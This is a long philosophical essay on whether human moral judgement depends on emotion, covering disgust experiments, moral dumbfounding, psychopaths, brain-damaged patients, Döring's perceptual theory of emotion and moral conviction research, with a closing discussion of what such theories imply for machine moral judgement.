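Emotion may still influence moral judgement despite these failures, because the experiments tested only incidental emotion, like the irritability of an assistant who has slept badly. They did not test emotions about the case itself, such as her alarm at the pills. Strohminger (2017), in *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, argues that we can learn very little from incidental disgust about the part that emotion normally plays. She adds that the experiments would have proved little even if they had worked, just as sad people doing worse in a maths exam would not show that mathematical thinking requires emotion.

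Emotions about the case are harder to study, because an experimenter who changes the emotion usually has to change the case too. Shaun Nichols found in 2002 that people treat a breach of etiquette more like a moral wrong when it is disgusting. But a disgusting breach may also upset other guests. When Edward Royzman and colleagues asked about someone who spits into a napkin at a dinner party, people's verdicts depended more on whether they thought anyone was negatively affected than on how disgusting they found the act. In another study, Royzman, Goodwin and Robert Leeman described dilemmas in which someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. Participants' beliefs about which choice would do less harm predicted their answers better than whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy.

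There is better evidence that anger influences moral judgement, though its effect also depends on what people think. *Emotion and moral judgment* (Avramova and Inbar, 2013) describes an experiment in which Julie Goldberg and colleagues showed people a video of a man beating up a helpless teenager. The participants then recommended punishments for other people whose carelessness had injured someone. Those who had become angrier at the attacker wanted harsher punishments, but only if they believed that he had got away with it. If they had heard that he was caught and punished, their anger made no difference to the later cases. People seem to have still been looking for justice, rather than simply carrying their anger over into whatever they judged next.

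Emotion probably influences some moral judgements, but how much is uncertain. The popular claim that a bad smell can make people's moral judgements harsher has very little support.

### Verdicts without reasons

Not every emotion is sufficient for moral judgement, since people feel disgust at mouldy bread without thinking that the bread has done wrong. Prinz and Sauer need only claim that certain emotions are sufficient in certain circumstances. Righteous anger is an obvious candidate, but if it already contains a judgement, as Cowie suggested, it can't show whether feelings alone can produce one.

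A better test is whether disgust can make people condemn something they would otherwise consider innocent. Wheatley and Haidt found that some of their hypnotised participants suspected a character of being up to no good when he had done nothing objectionable. Landy and Goodwin found 13 experiments of this kind, with an average effect of 0.21. The average was again larger in the published experiments (0.33) than in the unpublished ones (0.14), where it was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the larger effect would show only that disgust makes an innocent act look a bit worse on average, not that disgust alone can produce a verdict.

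The most famous evidence that emotion is sufficient for moral judgement is what Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. Haidt and colleagues told American students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex, use two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Many students said that this was wrong. When the interviewer rebutted their reasons, some admitted that they could not explain their view but kept it. Prinz concludes that they judged through emotion, without reasons.

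Eggers doubts that the students had run out of reasons. One of them objected that the couple might have a disabled child, and the interviewer answered that pregnancy was impossible because of the contraception. The student replied that abstinence is the safest sex. Eggers takes this to mean that the student still thought the risk mattered, however small, and moved on from the objection only because the interviewer would not accept it. Other students may have stuck to their verdict out of embarrassment or defiance. Eggers suggests having a different interviewer ask them again later, which seems sensible. He also cites experiments by Royzman and colleagues in 2015 and Matthew Stanley and colleagues in 2019 as strong evidence that people rarely keep a moral verdict while believing they have no reason for it.

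Even real dumbfounding would not show that emotion had produced the verdict, because people can follow rules they are unable to state. Native speakers of English know that "the red big bus" sounds wrong, but most cannot say why, and moral verdicts could work in the same way. The philosopher Peter Railton gives feeling a larger part in his explanation. He compares the reaction to Julie and Mark with the reaction to a game of Russian roulette in which nobody gets hurt. We still think the players were stupid to take the risk. Railton thinks experience can attune our feelings to the kinds of behaviour that tend to end badly, so the students may have been responding to a good reason that they could not put into words.

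If Railton is right, an emotion can be how someone responds to reasons, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two a verdict came from. This would help sentimentalists, but it would not show that the feeling was sufficient for a moral judgement, because the students also had to understand what Julie and Mark had done and take a question about its morality seriously. Eggers notes that Prinz and Sauer mostly fall back on the weaker claim about influence, that emotions can alter moral judgements in combination with other causes.

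### Patients who would push the man

Researchers have studied whether moral judgement needs emotion by testing people who have less of it. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low at the front of the brain, can blunt emotions such as compassion and guilt while leaving general intelligence largely intact. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave a series of dilemmas to six adults with this damage. These patients were considerably more willing than healthy people, or people with damage elsewhere in the brain, to approve of acts like pushing the man off the footbridge.

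Several other findings fit Greene's explanation that the patients lack the emotional alarm. Patients with frontotemporal dementia, which also dulls emotion, give similar answers. Avramova and Inbar report that healthy people sweat slightly more when they approve of sacrificing someone in such a dilemma, and that patients with ventromedial damage do not. Healthy people also become more willing to push the man after watching a funny video, perhaps because amusement counteracts the alarm.

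However, these results are weak evidence that emotion is necessary for moral judgement. The patients did make moral judgements, and they differed from other people only when directly harming someone would prevent a greater harm. They gave normal answers to dilemmas without this conflict, agreeing, for example, that it would be wrong to have someone assault your wife so that you could comfort her afterwards. So at most, the patients lacked something that affects how people resolve one kind of conflict.

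The patients may also have lacked something other than emotion. The same part of the brain helps people to plan, take other people's perspectives and combine different considerations in a decision. Avramova and Inbar suggest that the patients may not have realised how others would see their answers. The healthy participants may have sweated because they worried about looking callous rather than because they imagined the man's death. The effect of a mood also depends on more than how pleasant it is. Moral uplift is as pleasant as amusement, but it makes people less willing to sacrifice the man.

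Other psychologists question whether people who approve of pushing do the careful weighing that Greene describes. Kauppinen reports studies in which these people cared less than others about the man on the bridge, but no more about the five on the track. Guy Kahane and colleagues found that people also think slowly and deliberately when they reach a strict verdict that most of us find strange, such as Kant's view that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Slow thinking may therefore be a sign of an unusual verdict rather than of cost-benefit reasoning. Emotion still belongs in the explanation, because if a lack of sympathy for the man makes people readier to push him, then sympathy normally helps to hold them back.

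Eggers thinks the best evidence that emotion is necessary for moral judgement comes from people whose brain injuries happened in infancy. Steven Anderson and colleagues studied two such patients in 1999. Both stole and were violent, and when the researchers asked them about social dilemmas, they thought almost entirely about what would happen to themselves. People who suffer the same damage as adults usually still know the moral rules, even if they behave badly, but these two patients apparently never learned them.

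Two people are too few to support a general conclusion, and these two also had trouble planning and learning from consequences. Their problems may have come from those deficits instead. But the contrast with people injured as adults suggests that emotion may matter more for learning morality than for using it. A child who is never upset by another child's tears may find it hard to work out why hitting differs from talking in class. An adult who has already learned the difference might still know it after losing the feeling.

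### What psychopaths know

Psychopaths seem to be an even better test, because they have little empathy or guilt but can reason normally. In a 1995 study, the psychologist James Blair interviewed ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. He used a test that Elliot Turiel had developed for children, which measures whether people distinguish moral rules from conventions. Children do so from about the age of three. They say that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it. They also consider moral offences more serious.

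Blair's psychopaths did not make this distinction, and many philosophers and psychologists concluded that psychopaths do not make genuine moral judgements. On this interpretation, a psychopath who calls stealing wrong is only repeating what other people say. If that were true of everyone who lacks moral emotions, it would be strong evidence that emotion is necessary for moral judgement.

But the psychopaths treated talking in class as though it were morally wrong, even if the teacher allowed it. If they had failed to grasp morality, they should have made the opposite mistake and treated hitting as a mere breach of the rules. Blair suspected that they were trying to convince the staff that they had reformed. In a follow-up study the same year, psychopaths did rate moral offences as more serious than conventional ones, although they again failed the questions about permission and authority.

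In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a version of the test that made it harder for prisoners to give answers just to please the staff. They told 109 prisoners how many of the acts on a list were morally wrong regardless of any rule, and asked them to pick those acts out. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores did about as well as those with low scores. Prisoners with certain psychopathic traits did slightly worse, but so did those with lower intelligence. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld covered a wider range of moral tests and found only a small association between psychopathy and unusual moral judgements.

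Eggers also has an objection that does not depend on the numbers. Suppose a psychopath says that it would be wrong to talk in class even with the teacher's permission. That looks like a moral judgement, although a foolish one, so it makes little sense to use it as evidence that he makes no moral judgements. Someone could reply that he does not mean it, but they would need a reason from outside the test to doubt his sincerity. If that reason is that he feels nothing, the argument assumes what it was supposed to prove.

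People could still disagree about whether a psychopath who passes the test is judging in the full sense. He might know what is wrong the way a tourist knows what is rude, without caring about it himself. The disagreement is partly about whether a sincere moral judgement must involve some motivation to act on it, which more experiments of this kind will not settle. The experiments do show that someone with very little guilt or empathy can usually tell which acts are morally wrong, but not that someone with no emotions at all could. Psychopaths can be angry, bored or pleased with themselves, and most grew up among people who had moral feelings and taught them the rules.

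### From influence to constitution

Even if the evidence had shown that emotions influence moral judgements and are necessary for them, it would not follow that moral judgements consist of emotions. People need oxygen to do long division, and a noisy room can change the answer they get, but neither is part of the answer.

Brain scans show that areas associated with emotion are active when people think about moral problems. As Strohminger points out, this means only that the emotion and the judgement happen at about the same time. The emotion could come after the verdict, or it could come before and have no effect. Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser reviewed the research in 2009 and concluded that it did not show that emotions cause our intuitive verdicts, let alone that our moral concepts are emotional. William McAuliffe reviewed the evidence ten years later, after many of the failed replications.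 He accepted that emotions and moral judgements often occur together, but found little evidence that emotions directly cause or constitute the judgements.

Eggers argues that evidence that emotions influence moral judgements counts against the claim that moral judgements are emotions. If disgust causes a judgement, the two are different things. Prinz himself says that people consult their feelings when they decide whether something is wrong, which suggests that the feeling is evidence and the judgement is what they conclude from it. Prinz could answer that one emotion causes another, for example that disgust at a smell causes disapproval of a shoplifter, and that the disapproval is the judgement. But emotions can also cause beliefs, as when nervousness makes a passenger think the plane is likely to crash. Prinz would therefore need a further reason to think that the effect in the moral case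 is an emotion.

Another difficulty is that the two bodies of evidence are about different emotions. The experiments on influence were mostly about disgust, anger and happiness, whereas psychopaths and brain-damaged patients mainly lack empathy, compassion and guilt. Together, the results do not identify any one emotion that is both necessary for moral judgements and able to change them. Empathy would be an especially awkward choice for Prinz, because he has argued elsewhere that morality does not depend on it.

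Sentimentalists still have a good reply. Any sensible sentimentalist accepts that someone can judge slavery wrong while feeling nothing at that moment. On their view, the judgement requires a lasting disposition to feel, which would show itself if the person read a slave's memoir or met someone who defended the trade. In the same way, a man still loves his children while he is asleep. Sauer's definition accordingly requires that the judge be *disposed* to approve or disapprove. If this is right, experiments with foul smells were never a fair test, because they produce a passing feeling rather than a settled attitude.

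Some evidence connects moral views with lasting emotional tendencies. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022) combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily people are disgusted and how harshly they judge. This is modest but much more robust than the findings about bad smells. The correlation doesn't show which came first, though. Landy and Goodwin suggest that people with strict standards may notice more dog mess and unwashed neighbours, and so feel disgusted more often. Political conservatism might also explain both tendencies. Or some people may just react strongly to everything. In *Reevaluating Moral Disgust*, Landy and Jared Piazza found that people who are sensitive to many other kinds of feeling are also harsher moral judges, and that easily disgusted people make more extreme non-moral judgements too.

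The sentimentalist's reply also requires the woman at breakfast to have a disposition to be outraged by slavery in particular, rather than a general tendency to be disgusted. She almost certainly has that disposition, but a rationalist would expect her to have it too, because someone who believes that slavery was a terrible wrong is likely to be angered by a vivid description of it. Both theories predict that the belief and the disposition will go together, so finding them together does not help us decide between the theories.

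The two theories disagree about someone who has lost the disposition but still gives the same verdicts. Psychopaths and people with brain damage are the closest real cases, and they mostly give normal answers to simple moral questions. If their answers are real moral judgements, the disposition is not necessary for moral judgement. A sentimentalist can say that the answers are not real moral judgements, but needs an independent reason for saying so. The dispute is then about what to call moral judgement rather than about psychology, since both sides agree on what these people say and feel.

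Neo-sentimentalists can avoid most of this trouble. On their view, the woman at breakfast believes that outrage at slavery is fitting, and she can believe this without being outraged. Eggers prefers a theory of this general kind (though he calls it rationalist), partly because it easily accommodates the experiments. If people's moral judgements are beliefs about which feelings or desires are appropriate, their feelings will naturally sway them, and people who feel less will sometimes judge differently. But the experiments lend the theory little support, because it is compatible with almost any result they could have had. Its defenders also have to explain what makes an emotion fitting. Kauppinen imagines a dictator who will torture you unless you admire him. His threat gives you an excellent reason to want to admire him, but it doesn't make him any more admirable.

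### What remains of the premise

When people refuse to push the man off the footbridge, their horror or sympathy is probably part of the reason, and feelings probably affect other moral judgements too. The evidence does not support the rationalist picture of emotion as a mere by-product, but it also does not support the claim that human moral judgements consist of emotions, or that nobody could make one without them. Kauppinen thinks that reasoning must play some part as well, because our emotional responses often conflict, but that emotion may explain where the reasoning starts. The care assistant can reason at length about whether to keep the woman's secret, but she might never have begun if she had not cared what happened to the woman.

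This evidence supports at least a weak version of the first premise, that people's emotional responses to a case help to produce some of their moral judgements, especially when avoiding a greater harm would mean hurting someone directly. People may also need emotions to learn morality, though this is much less certain. Emotion-like states could therefore have a role in a machine's moral judgement, but it remains open how large that role would have to be and whether something other than emotion could fill it equally well.

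## Emotions as perceptions of value

Döring argues in *Seeing What to Do* (2007) that emotions are a kind of perception, so they can be evidence for a moral judgement as well as prompting people to think. Philosophers call theories of this kind perceptualism. Milona (2021), in *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, defines it as the view that emotional experiences essentially involve affective representations of value that are not beliefs.

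### An argument from action

Döring starts from the example of a man who judges that it is wrong to mistreat his wife. Döring thinks this judgement must be able to move him to stop, even if something else, such as his temper, sometimes overrides it. If he stops only because he happens to feel sorry for her, his judgement has not guided him. The same sympathy could have led him to help her commit a crime.

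Döring looks for a mental state that can both justify an action and motivate it, because the two standard explanations of how reasons move people both seem to fail. Followers of Hume say that desires move people. Against this, Döring borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees, although he sees nothing good about doing so. The urge explains his behaviour but gives him no reason for it. Followers of Kant say that the judgement that one ought to do something can move a person by itself. Such a judgement supplies a reason, but Döring doubts that pure reason can motivate anyone.

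Her main example is an onlooker who sees someone harshly punish a toddler for accidentally dropping an ice cream. The onlooker becomes indignant and steps in. The argument has four premises:

1. An emotion represents its object as having some value, good or bad, so it can be correct or incorrect.
2. A person can accept what an emotion represents without inferring it from anything else.
3. Emotions motivate, because they represent things in the light of what the person cares about.
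4. When a judgement rests on an emotion, the emotion's motivating force passes to the judgement.

If all four are true, the onlooker's indignation can justify her judgement that the punishment is unjust, and that judgement can move her to protest.

On the first premise, having an emotion is like seeing a cat on a mat. Sight represents the cat as being there, but it can be wrong, since what looks like a cat in poor light may be a rat. Indignation likewise represents the punishment as unjust, and can be wrong. A headache, by contrast, doesn't represent anything as being the case. Döring leaves open what kind of thing a value is, so she doesn't have to hold that injustice is part of the world in the way cats are.

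Döring supports the second premise by pointing out that people see a vertical line with a dot above it as the letter "i" without having to work it out. She thinks we recognise some values in the same way. Suppose a man's irritating behaviour becomes so exaggerated that you start to find it funny, but your friend does not. You can point out what makes it funny, but nothing you mention will force your friend to infer that it is. He might guess correctly, by what Döring calls "purely intellectual pattern recognition". In her view, he would then be predicting that the behaviour is amusing, and strictly speaking would not be in a position to say that it is. She accepts that danger is easier to infer, since anyone can work out that a gorilla is dangerous if its cage is open.

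The third premise does not treat emotions as desires. Someone grieving for a dead friend cannot have the goal of undoing the death, but grief still makes people cry out or kiss a photograph. Döring explains this by arguing that an emotion includes a sense of how the world ought to be. This differs from a view about what anyone ought to do, because the world can fall short even when nobody can put it right.

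The fourth premise is the weakest. To get from "this is unjust" to "I ought to step in", the onlooker relies on beliefs about what stepping in would achieve and whether it is her responsibility. Döring thinks that the emotion's motivation carries over to the final judgement because the emotion justifies that judgement. But motivation is often lost along the way. A smoker frightened by an X-ray may conclude that he ought to throw away his lighter and feel no inclination to do it. Döring allows for "friction" and "seeping losses" as the distance between emotion and judgement grows. But if some of the motivation can be lost, it is hard to see why all of it couldn't be. The smoker's judgement would then not move him at all, which is what Döring wanted to rule out.

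The first two premises matter more to whether emotion can support moral judgements, and they could be true even if the fourth is false. But they do not show that emotions are good evidence. Döring asks what it makes sense for a person to do if she trusts her emotion, and leaves open when she is entitled to trust it.

### What the assistant sees in the sewing box

When the assistant finds the pills, she feels afraid for the woman. If she takes the fear at face value, she judges that the woman is in danger. To decide whether to keep the secret, she also needs to know whether the woman understands the risk and whether it is her own place to intervene, and she cannot learn either from her fear. She may also feel that it would be shabby to ring the daughter after the woman has trusted her. On Döring's theory, both emotions can give her prima facie reasons, but the theory does not settle which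 reason is stronger.

So the assistant cannot simply see the answer. Döring nevertheless concludes that doing the right thing is mainly a matter of seeing things right, provided that emotions turn out to be about as reliable as the senses. Her best support for this is that people must see a situation in some way before they can apply a principle to it. If the assistant sees two weeks of untaken pills as a forgetful patient's lapse, she will think about how to get the woman to take them, but if she sees an adult's decision, she will think about whether to respect it. How she sees the pills settles much of her moral judgement before she begins to reason. Emotion may shape how she sees them, although habit and training could too. For example, a nurse who has filled in hundreds of forms about "non-compliance" may see a lapse without feeling anything.

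### When the feeling will not go away

Emotions sometimes persist when people know they are unfounded. Döring uses Catherine Elgin's example of Fiona, who has studied frogs carefully and knows that they are harmless but is still afraid of them. This is a problem for the view that emotions are judgements. If Fiona's fear were the judgement that frogs are dangerous, she would contradict herself every time she saw one.

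Döring compares Fiona's fear with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of the same length look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. Measuring the lines does not make them look equal. Someone can say without contradiction, "I know that they are the same length, but I see one as longer," but it would be very odd to say, "I know that they are the same length, but I believe that one is longer." Fiona can likewise say that she knows frogs are harmless but that they look dangerous to her. Döring calls this "conflict without contradiction", as Laasik (2020) reports in *Recalcitrant Emotions*. Fiona's fear therefore resembles sight more than belief.

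The philosopher Bennett Helm objects that there is not even a conflict in the visual case, because people who know about the illusion dismiss the appearance and are not torn. Döring replies that people normally trust both their eyes and their judgement to inform them about the world, so the two conflict whenever they differ, even if it is easy to decide which to believe.

This reply does not explain why fear that persists against one's own judgement seems worse than an illusion. The editors of *Emotional Recalcitrance*, a planned collection of papers in Synthese, point out that having an optical illusion isn't irrational, whereas someone who fears a dog she judges harmless seems to be failing in some way. *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* also calls the analogy between such emotions and illusions misleading. The philosopher Christine Tappolet, however, argues that these emotions are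 a kind of perceptual illusion.

Döring gives a fuller answer in *What's Wrong With Recalcitrant Emotions?* (2015). She denies that the lingering emotion is irrational. People become incoherent only if they let it influence their reasoning or actions. It can still seem irrational to us because it challenges the person's sense of who she is as an agent. For instance, a doctor who prides herself on her calm may be ashamed of her fear of needles, but the fear doesn't make her thinking inconsistent.

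Part of the difference may be that emotions are easier to train. Fiona could probably lose her fear by spending time with frogs, but nobody can make the Müller-Lyer lines look equal by staring at them. We may therefore blame Fiona a little for not having tried. Laasik similarly argues that, in perception generally, people can be at fault for failing to take a closer look. If the assistant is still uneasy after reading on the label that the pills are vitamins, she has done nothing wrong, but if she rings the doctor anyway, she is acting on a feeling she does not believe.

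### Huck Finn's better judgement

The same independence allows an emotion to be right when a judgement is wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, then decides that he ought to turn him in. When slave hunters give him the chance, he lies to protect Jim, then blames himself for being weak. Döring thinks that Huck's sympathy was right and his principles were wrong. She adds that a reader who shares the sympathy might conclude that slavery is inhuman, even if this did not follow from any principle the reader had held before. In a later article, Döring (2009) describes Huck's sympathy as a new and better perception of value. She accepts that society and culture partly determine such perceptions, but denies that this makes them arbitrary.

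However, we can tell that Huck's feeling was the better guide because we already know slavery is wrong. A man who grew up among slave owners might come to believe sincerely in racial equality but still feel revulsion when a black neighbour sits down to eat with him. His feeling also conflicts with his considered judgement, but here the judgement is right. The conflict alone therefore cannot show whether to trust the emotion or the principle.

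The assistant might be in a similar position. Suppose her employer requires her to report all missed medication, and she agrees with the rule but cannot bring herself to phone. She may have noticed that the rule does not suit a woman who has thought carefully about her own treatment, or she may just hate awkward phone calls.

One way to find out is to see how the feeling changes as the person learns more of the facts, much as we check what we see by moving closer. Huck's sympathy grew out of long days on a raft with Jim, whereas the other man's revulsion would probably weaken if he ate with his neighbour every week. If the assistant talks to the woman, and her reluctance gets stronger as she learns how much thought went into the decision, that is some evidence that she was responding to something real. The test is fallible, since people also grow fond of charming swindlers.

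### Whether emotions can justify anything

It would be strange to ask a person for her reasons for seeing a cat on the mat, but it makes sense to ask why she is angry with someone, and "no reason" would be a poor answer. *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* responds to an argument that, because we can always ask why someone feels an emotion, emotions can never be conclusive reasons for beliefs about value.

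A perceptualist can reply that giving reasons for an emotion may be like explaining why a mark looks like an "i". You point to the line and the dot, but you didn't infer the letter from them. Similarly, the assistant can point to the daughter's shouting and her mother's flinch. In *Emotions and their Reasons*, Silva (2022) distinguishes two accounts of what responding to reasons involves for emotions. One requires the ability to deliberate by following norms, and the other requires only a basic relation between facts and attitudes. On the second account, emotions could respond to reasons without anything like an argument, which would make them more like perception.

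Still, anger often depends on beliefs, while sight usually does not. If the assistant is angry because a neighbour made up a story that the daughter steals from her mother, a judgement based on that anger is no better supported than the gossip. Anger is therefore poorly suited to justifying judgements without needing justification itself. But a perceptualist need only claim that emotions provide some evidence, which further facts can outweigh.

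*In Defense of the Content-Priority View of Emotion* (Mueller, 2021) argues for a rival view, on which awareness of value comes before the emotion. The assistant would first notice that the woman is in danger and then become afraid. If that is right, fear is a response to danger the assistant has already noticed, and something else must explain how the assistant noticed it.

The philosopher Michael Brady gives emotions a smaller role in finding things out than Döring does. He thinks that they capture our attention and prompt us to look for reasons, and that those reasons justify our beliefs. Fear makes the assistant read the leaflet in the pill packet. Once she has read that stopping the drug suddenly is dangerous, she can justify her belief by citing the leaflet, and mentioning her fear would add nothing to that justification.

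Brady's view is convincing about danger, which people can establish in other ways, but less so about humiliation. The assistant could list everything the daughter said and how loudly she said it, and someone could accept the whole list without seeing that the daughter had humiliated her mother. Emotion may be how the assistant recognises that these facts amount to humiliation. But the assistant might still be wrong, and she would need to think about the case to find out. Szigeti (2021), in *Emotions as indeterminate justifiers*, takes a middle position, granting emotions a significant part in what we know about value but denying that they are the final authority on it.

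### Judge and party

Emotions also depend on what a person already cares about. An assistant may be frightened by the pills because she cares about the woman, or only because she wants to keep her own job, and the fear might feel much the same either way. Pál Wallin concludes in *Affective Engagement* that emotions express our cares and commitments and do not represent value at all. On this account, whether an emotion is fitting depends on the particular person who has it.

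A perceptualist can answer that concerns help people notice values but don't create them. A birdwatcher's interest in birds helps her hear a rare warbler that everyone else on the path misses, but the warbler would be there whether or not she was interested. Someone who cares about the woman may similarly notice how quiet she becomes when her daughter arrives. This works well when the concern suits the case. The assistant who fears for her job also perceives a real danger, but the danger is to herself, and her fear is not evidence of whether silence would wrong the woman. To use an emotion as moral evidence, we therefore need to know which concern it came from.

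Ronald de Sousa, another philosopher who compares emotions with perceptions, raised a more general worry. We use emotions to make moral judgements, including judgements about emotions themselves, as when we call someone's envy petty, so these judgements seem not to be impartial. If we ask whether the assistant's anger at the daughter is fitting, we may be relying on our own anger, or on our sympathy for a tired woman with a difficult mother.

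The senses have a version of this problem, because we use sight to read the ruler that corrects the Müller-Lyer illusion. But nearly everyone gets the same reading from a ruler, and we have nothing like it for injustice. De Sousa proposes bringing our emotional attitudes into balance with each other, in the light of reason and the facts. This can expose an isolated prejudice, but it helps less when a whole community shares one, as Huck's did, because its members' emotions may support each other. Outsiders and victims then matter a great deal, since their emotions are most likely to conflict with the community's.

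### What the theory would require of a machine

Döring does not discuss machines in *Seeing What to Do*, but we can infer from her theory that an artificial judge would need much more than a state that causes the right verdicts.

The machine would need states that represent value. A counter that goes up whenever the woman misses a dose is not enough, because it tracks doses and would rise just as fast if the pills were vitamins. A state that represented danger would have to depend on what the pills were for and how ill she was, and it would be mistaken if she were safe. It would also have to be able to conflict with the machine's other conclusions. An artificial fear that merely repeated the conclusions of the machine's reasoning could never correct that reasoning in the way that Huck's sympathy might have corrected his.

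The machine must also be able to doubt these states. It might treat an alarm as a reason to believe that the woman is in danger, but stop trusting the alarm after learning that it often goes off for no good reason. Ideally the machine would then recalibrate it. A machine that suppressed every alarm that conflicted with its rules would lose the benefit of having alarms, but obeying all of them would make it act on unfounded fears, as a person with a phobia does.

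It is harder to say what would make the machine's concerns its own. Its developers would have chosen or trained them, but people also get their concerns from elsewhere, including their parents, so where a concern came from cannot settle whose it is. A better sign might be how widely the concern affects what the machine notices. An assistant that cared about the woman's welfare would notice her untouched lunch and her cold flat, even if nobody had told it to check for them. If it mainly cared about protecting its manufacturer from complaints, its alarm at the hidden pills might accurately reflect the risk of a lawsuit without being any guide to what it owed her.

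Döring also defines an emotion as a conscious state, and she rejects theories that explain what an emotion is about in purely functional terms and add the feeling afterwards. Reisenzein and Döring (2009), in *Ten Perspectives on Emotional Experience*, observe that even theorists who are reluctant to identify emotions with experiences usually think that experience is an essential part of them. On a strict reading, an unfelt state could not be an emotional perception, however accurate it was. Someone could drop the requirement that emotions be felt and keep the rest of the theory, but they would have to show that unfelt states can support genuine moral judgements.

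Brady's account requires less of a machine. If emotions only direct attention to reasons, a machine could manage with an alarm that made it investigate the right things, as long as it could understand what it found. Döring's theory also allows a machine with no emotions to make some of these judgements, because she accepts that people can infer danger. Such a machine could work out from the woman's prescription and medical records that she was at risk. It might also be able to work out that her daughter had humiliated her, but that depends on whether humiliation is more like danger or more like being funny.

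## Moral conviction and what emotion contributes to it

Döring wanted to use emotion to explain how a moral judgement can move someone to act. The care assistant may judge that she ought to tell the doctor about the pills. She may then drop the idea when the woman protests, or she may be ready to lose her job over it, in which case she has a moral conviction. Psychologists have studied such convictions for about twenty years, mostly by asking people about politics.

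### Preferences, conventions and convictions

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues distinguish three kinds of attitude. Preferences are matters of taste, and people rarely mind if others don't share them. Conventions depend on a group or an authority. For example, Americans think it is wrong to drive on the left at home but fine in Britain. People who hold a moral conviction see it as true everywhere, regardless of the law or what other people think. If the assistant objects to keeping the secret only because her employer's handbook forbids it, she is following a convention, and she could change her mind if the handbook changed.

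Moral conviction also differs from strong feeling and from certainty. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) point out in *Opposing torture* that someone may loathe the idea of eating insects, and think it very important never to do so, without having a moral conviction about it. Someone can also be certain that tea is better than coffee without seeing the preference as a moral matter.

Researchers typically measure moral conviction by asking people how far their feelings about an issue reflect their core moral beliefs, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much), as Skitka, Hanson and colleagues explain in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (2021). The researchers do not decide in advance which issues are moral, because people disagree about that. For example, 31 per cent of Americans say that abortion is not a moral issue. Researchers predicted that people who score highly would be readier to act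 and more resistant to pressure. These predictions could have turned out to be false, because the measure includes neither trait.

### What conviction predicts

Most of them have held up fairly well. Across three studies of 21 issues, the strength of people's convictions correlated at 0.50 with how objectively true they thought their position was, and at 0.44 with how universally they thought it applied. In an analysis of 39,085 cases, people with stronger convictions about a cause or candidate were also more likely to vote or campaign, and the link was equally strong on the left and the right.

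People with strong moral convictions are less tolerant of disagreement. They sit further away from someone they believe disagrees with them and are less willing to compromise. They also judge authorities by results. When the US Supreme Court ruled on physician-assisted suicide in 2006, people's convictions about the issue were a better predictor of whether they thought the decision was fair than their earlier opinion of the Court. In an experiment, Mullen and Nadler gave people a legal decision to read and lent them a pen. People were more likely to steal the pen if the decision had gone against their moral convictions.

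However, moral conviction gives only modest protection against pressure from a majority. Aramovich and colleagues studied 163 American students who opposed torturing suspected terrorists. Each student believed they were exchanging opinions by computer with four other students, but the researchers had scripted the replies. In one condition all four supported torture, and in the other one of the four slightly opposed it. On a scale from −3 (strong opposition) to +3 (strong support), the students' average position moved from −2.28 to −0.20, and 80 per cent softened their opposition.

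Each extra point of moral conviction on the five-point scale reduced the shift in students' answers by about 0.32 points, even after the researchers allowed for certainty, importance and religious conviction. But conviction explained only 2 per cent more of the variation in the answers, and having one ally made more difference than two extra points of conviction. The students gave almost the same answers in private afterwards, so they were probably not just being polite. Their average conviction had been 3.7 out of 5, which suggests that many people with fairly firm moral views will still give way to a few strangers on a screen.

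### Which comes first

People with moral convictions about an issue have stronger emotions about it than people who hold equally strong views without moral conviction. Emotion could produce conviction, conviction could produce emotion, or something else could produce both. Skitka and colleagues conclude that emotion and conviction influence each other. During the 2012 US presidential campaign, people with stronger moral convictions about the candidates became more enthusiastic about their own candidate and more hostile to the other. Emotions also predicted later changes in conviction, and did so more reliably than beliefs about the harm a candidate might do.

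Wisneski and Skitka tested the first direction by showing people pictures of aborted fetuses, unrelated disgusting pictures (such as overflowing toilets), or neutral pictures of office furniture. Only the pictures of fetuses strengthened people's convictions about abortion, which fits the earlier finding that disgust from an unrelated source hardly affects moral verdicts. The pictures had this effect only when they appeared for long enough for people to recognize them. The increase in conviction was related to how disgusted people said they felt, but not to their anger or to how harmful they thought abortion was. This does not prove that disgust strengthened their convictions, because a picture of a fetus also gives people information and may remind them of things they already believe.

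Emotion may be less effective at making people see something as a moral issue in the first place. Feinberg and colleagues followed people who took a course or watched a series of videos about the suffering of farm animals. Those who came to see eating meat as a moral issue felt more disgust and guilt, but they also recognised more harm and connected meat with moral beliefs they already had. Some people reacted against the message and moralised meat less than before. *Moralizing Consent*, a study of a campaign at university parties, reviews this research and concludes that emotion is more likely to strengthen a moral attitude than to make a non-moral attitude moral. If so, an assistant's alarm about the pills might strengthen her view about secrecy without being what made secrecy a moral question for her.

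### Whether a sincere judgement must motivate

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can make a moral judgement without being at all motivated to act on it. Motivational internalists say that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it, although other motives may be stronger. Externalists say that the motivation comes from something else, such as a desire to be good or to be well thought of. On their view, an assistant without any such desire could sincerely judge that she ought to ring the doctor and feel no inclination to do so.

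*In Defense of Emotion-Based Approach to Moral Motivation* (Wang, 2023) sets out Prinz's defence of internalism. Prinz argues that moral judgements motivate people because they consist of emotional attitudes, which motivate people. To show how powerfully emotion keeps people to rules, he uses an experience of the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who asked his students to request seats from passengers on the New York subway. When Milgram tried it himself, he could hardly get the words out and felt ill.

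The example supports the claim that emotions motivate, but it gives little support to the claim that moral judgements consist of emotions. Asking a stranger for a seat is a bit rude, but Milgram presumably did not think it was immoral, so he seems to have felt the distress without making the moral judgement.

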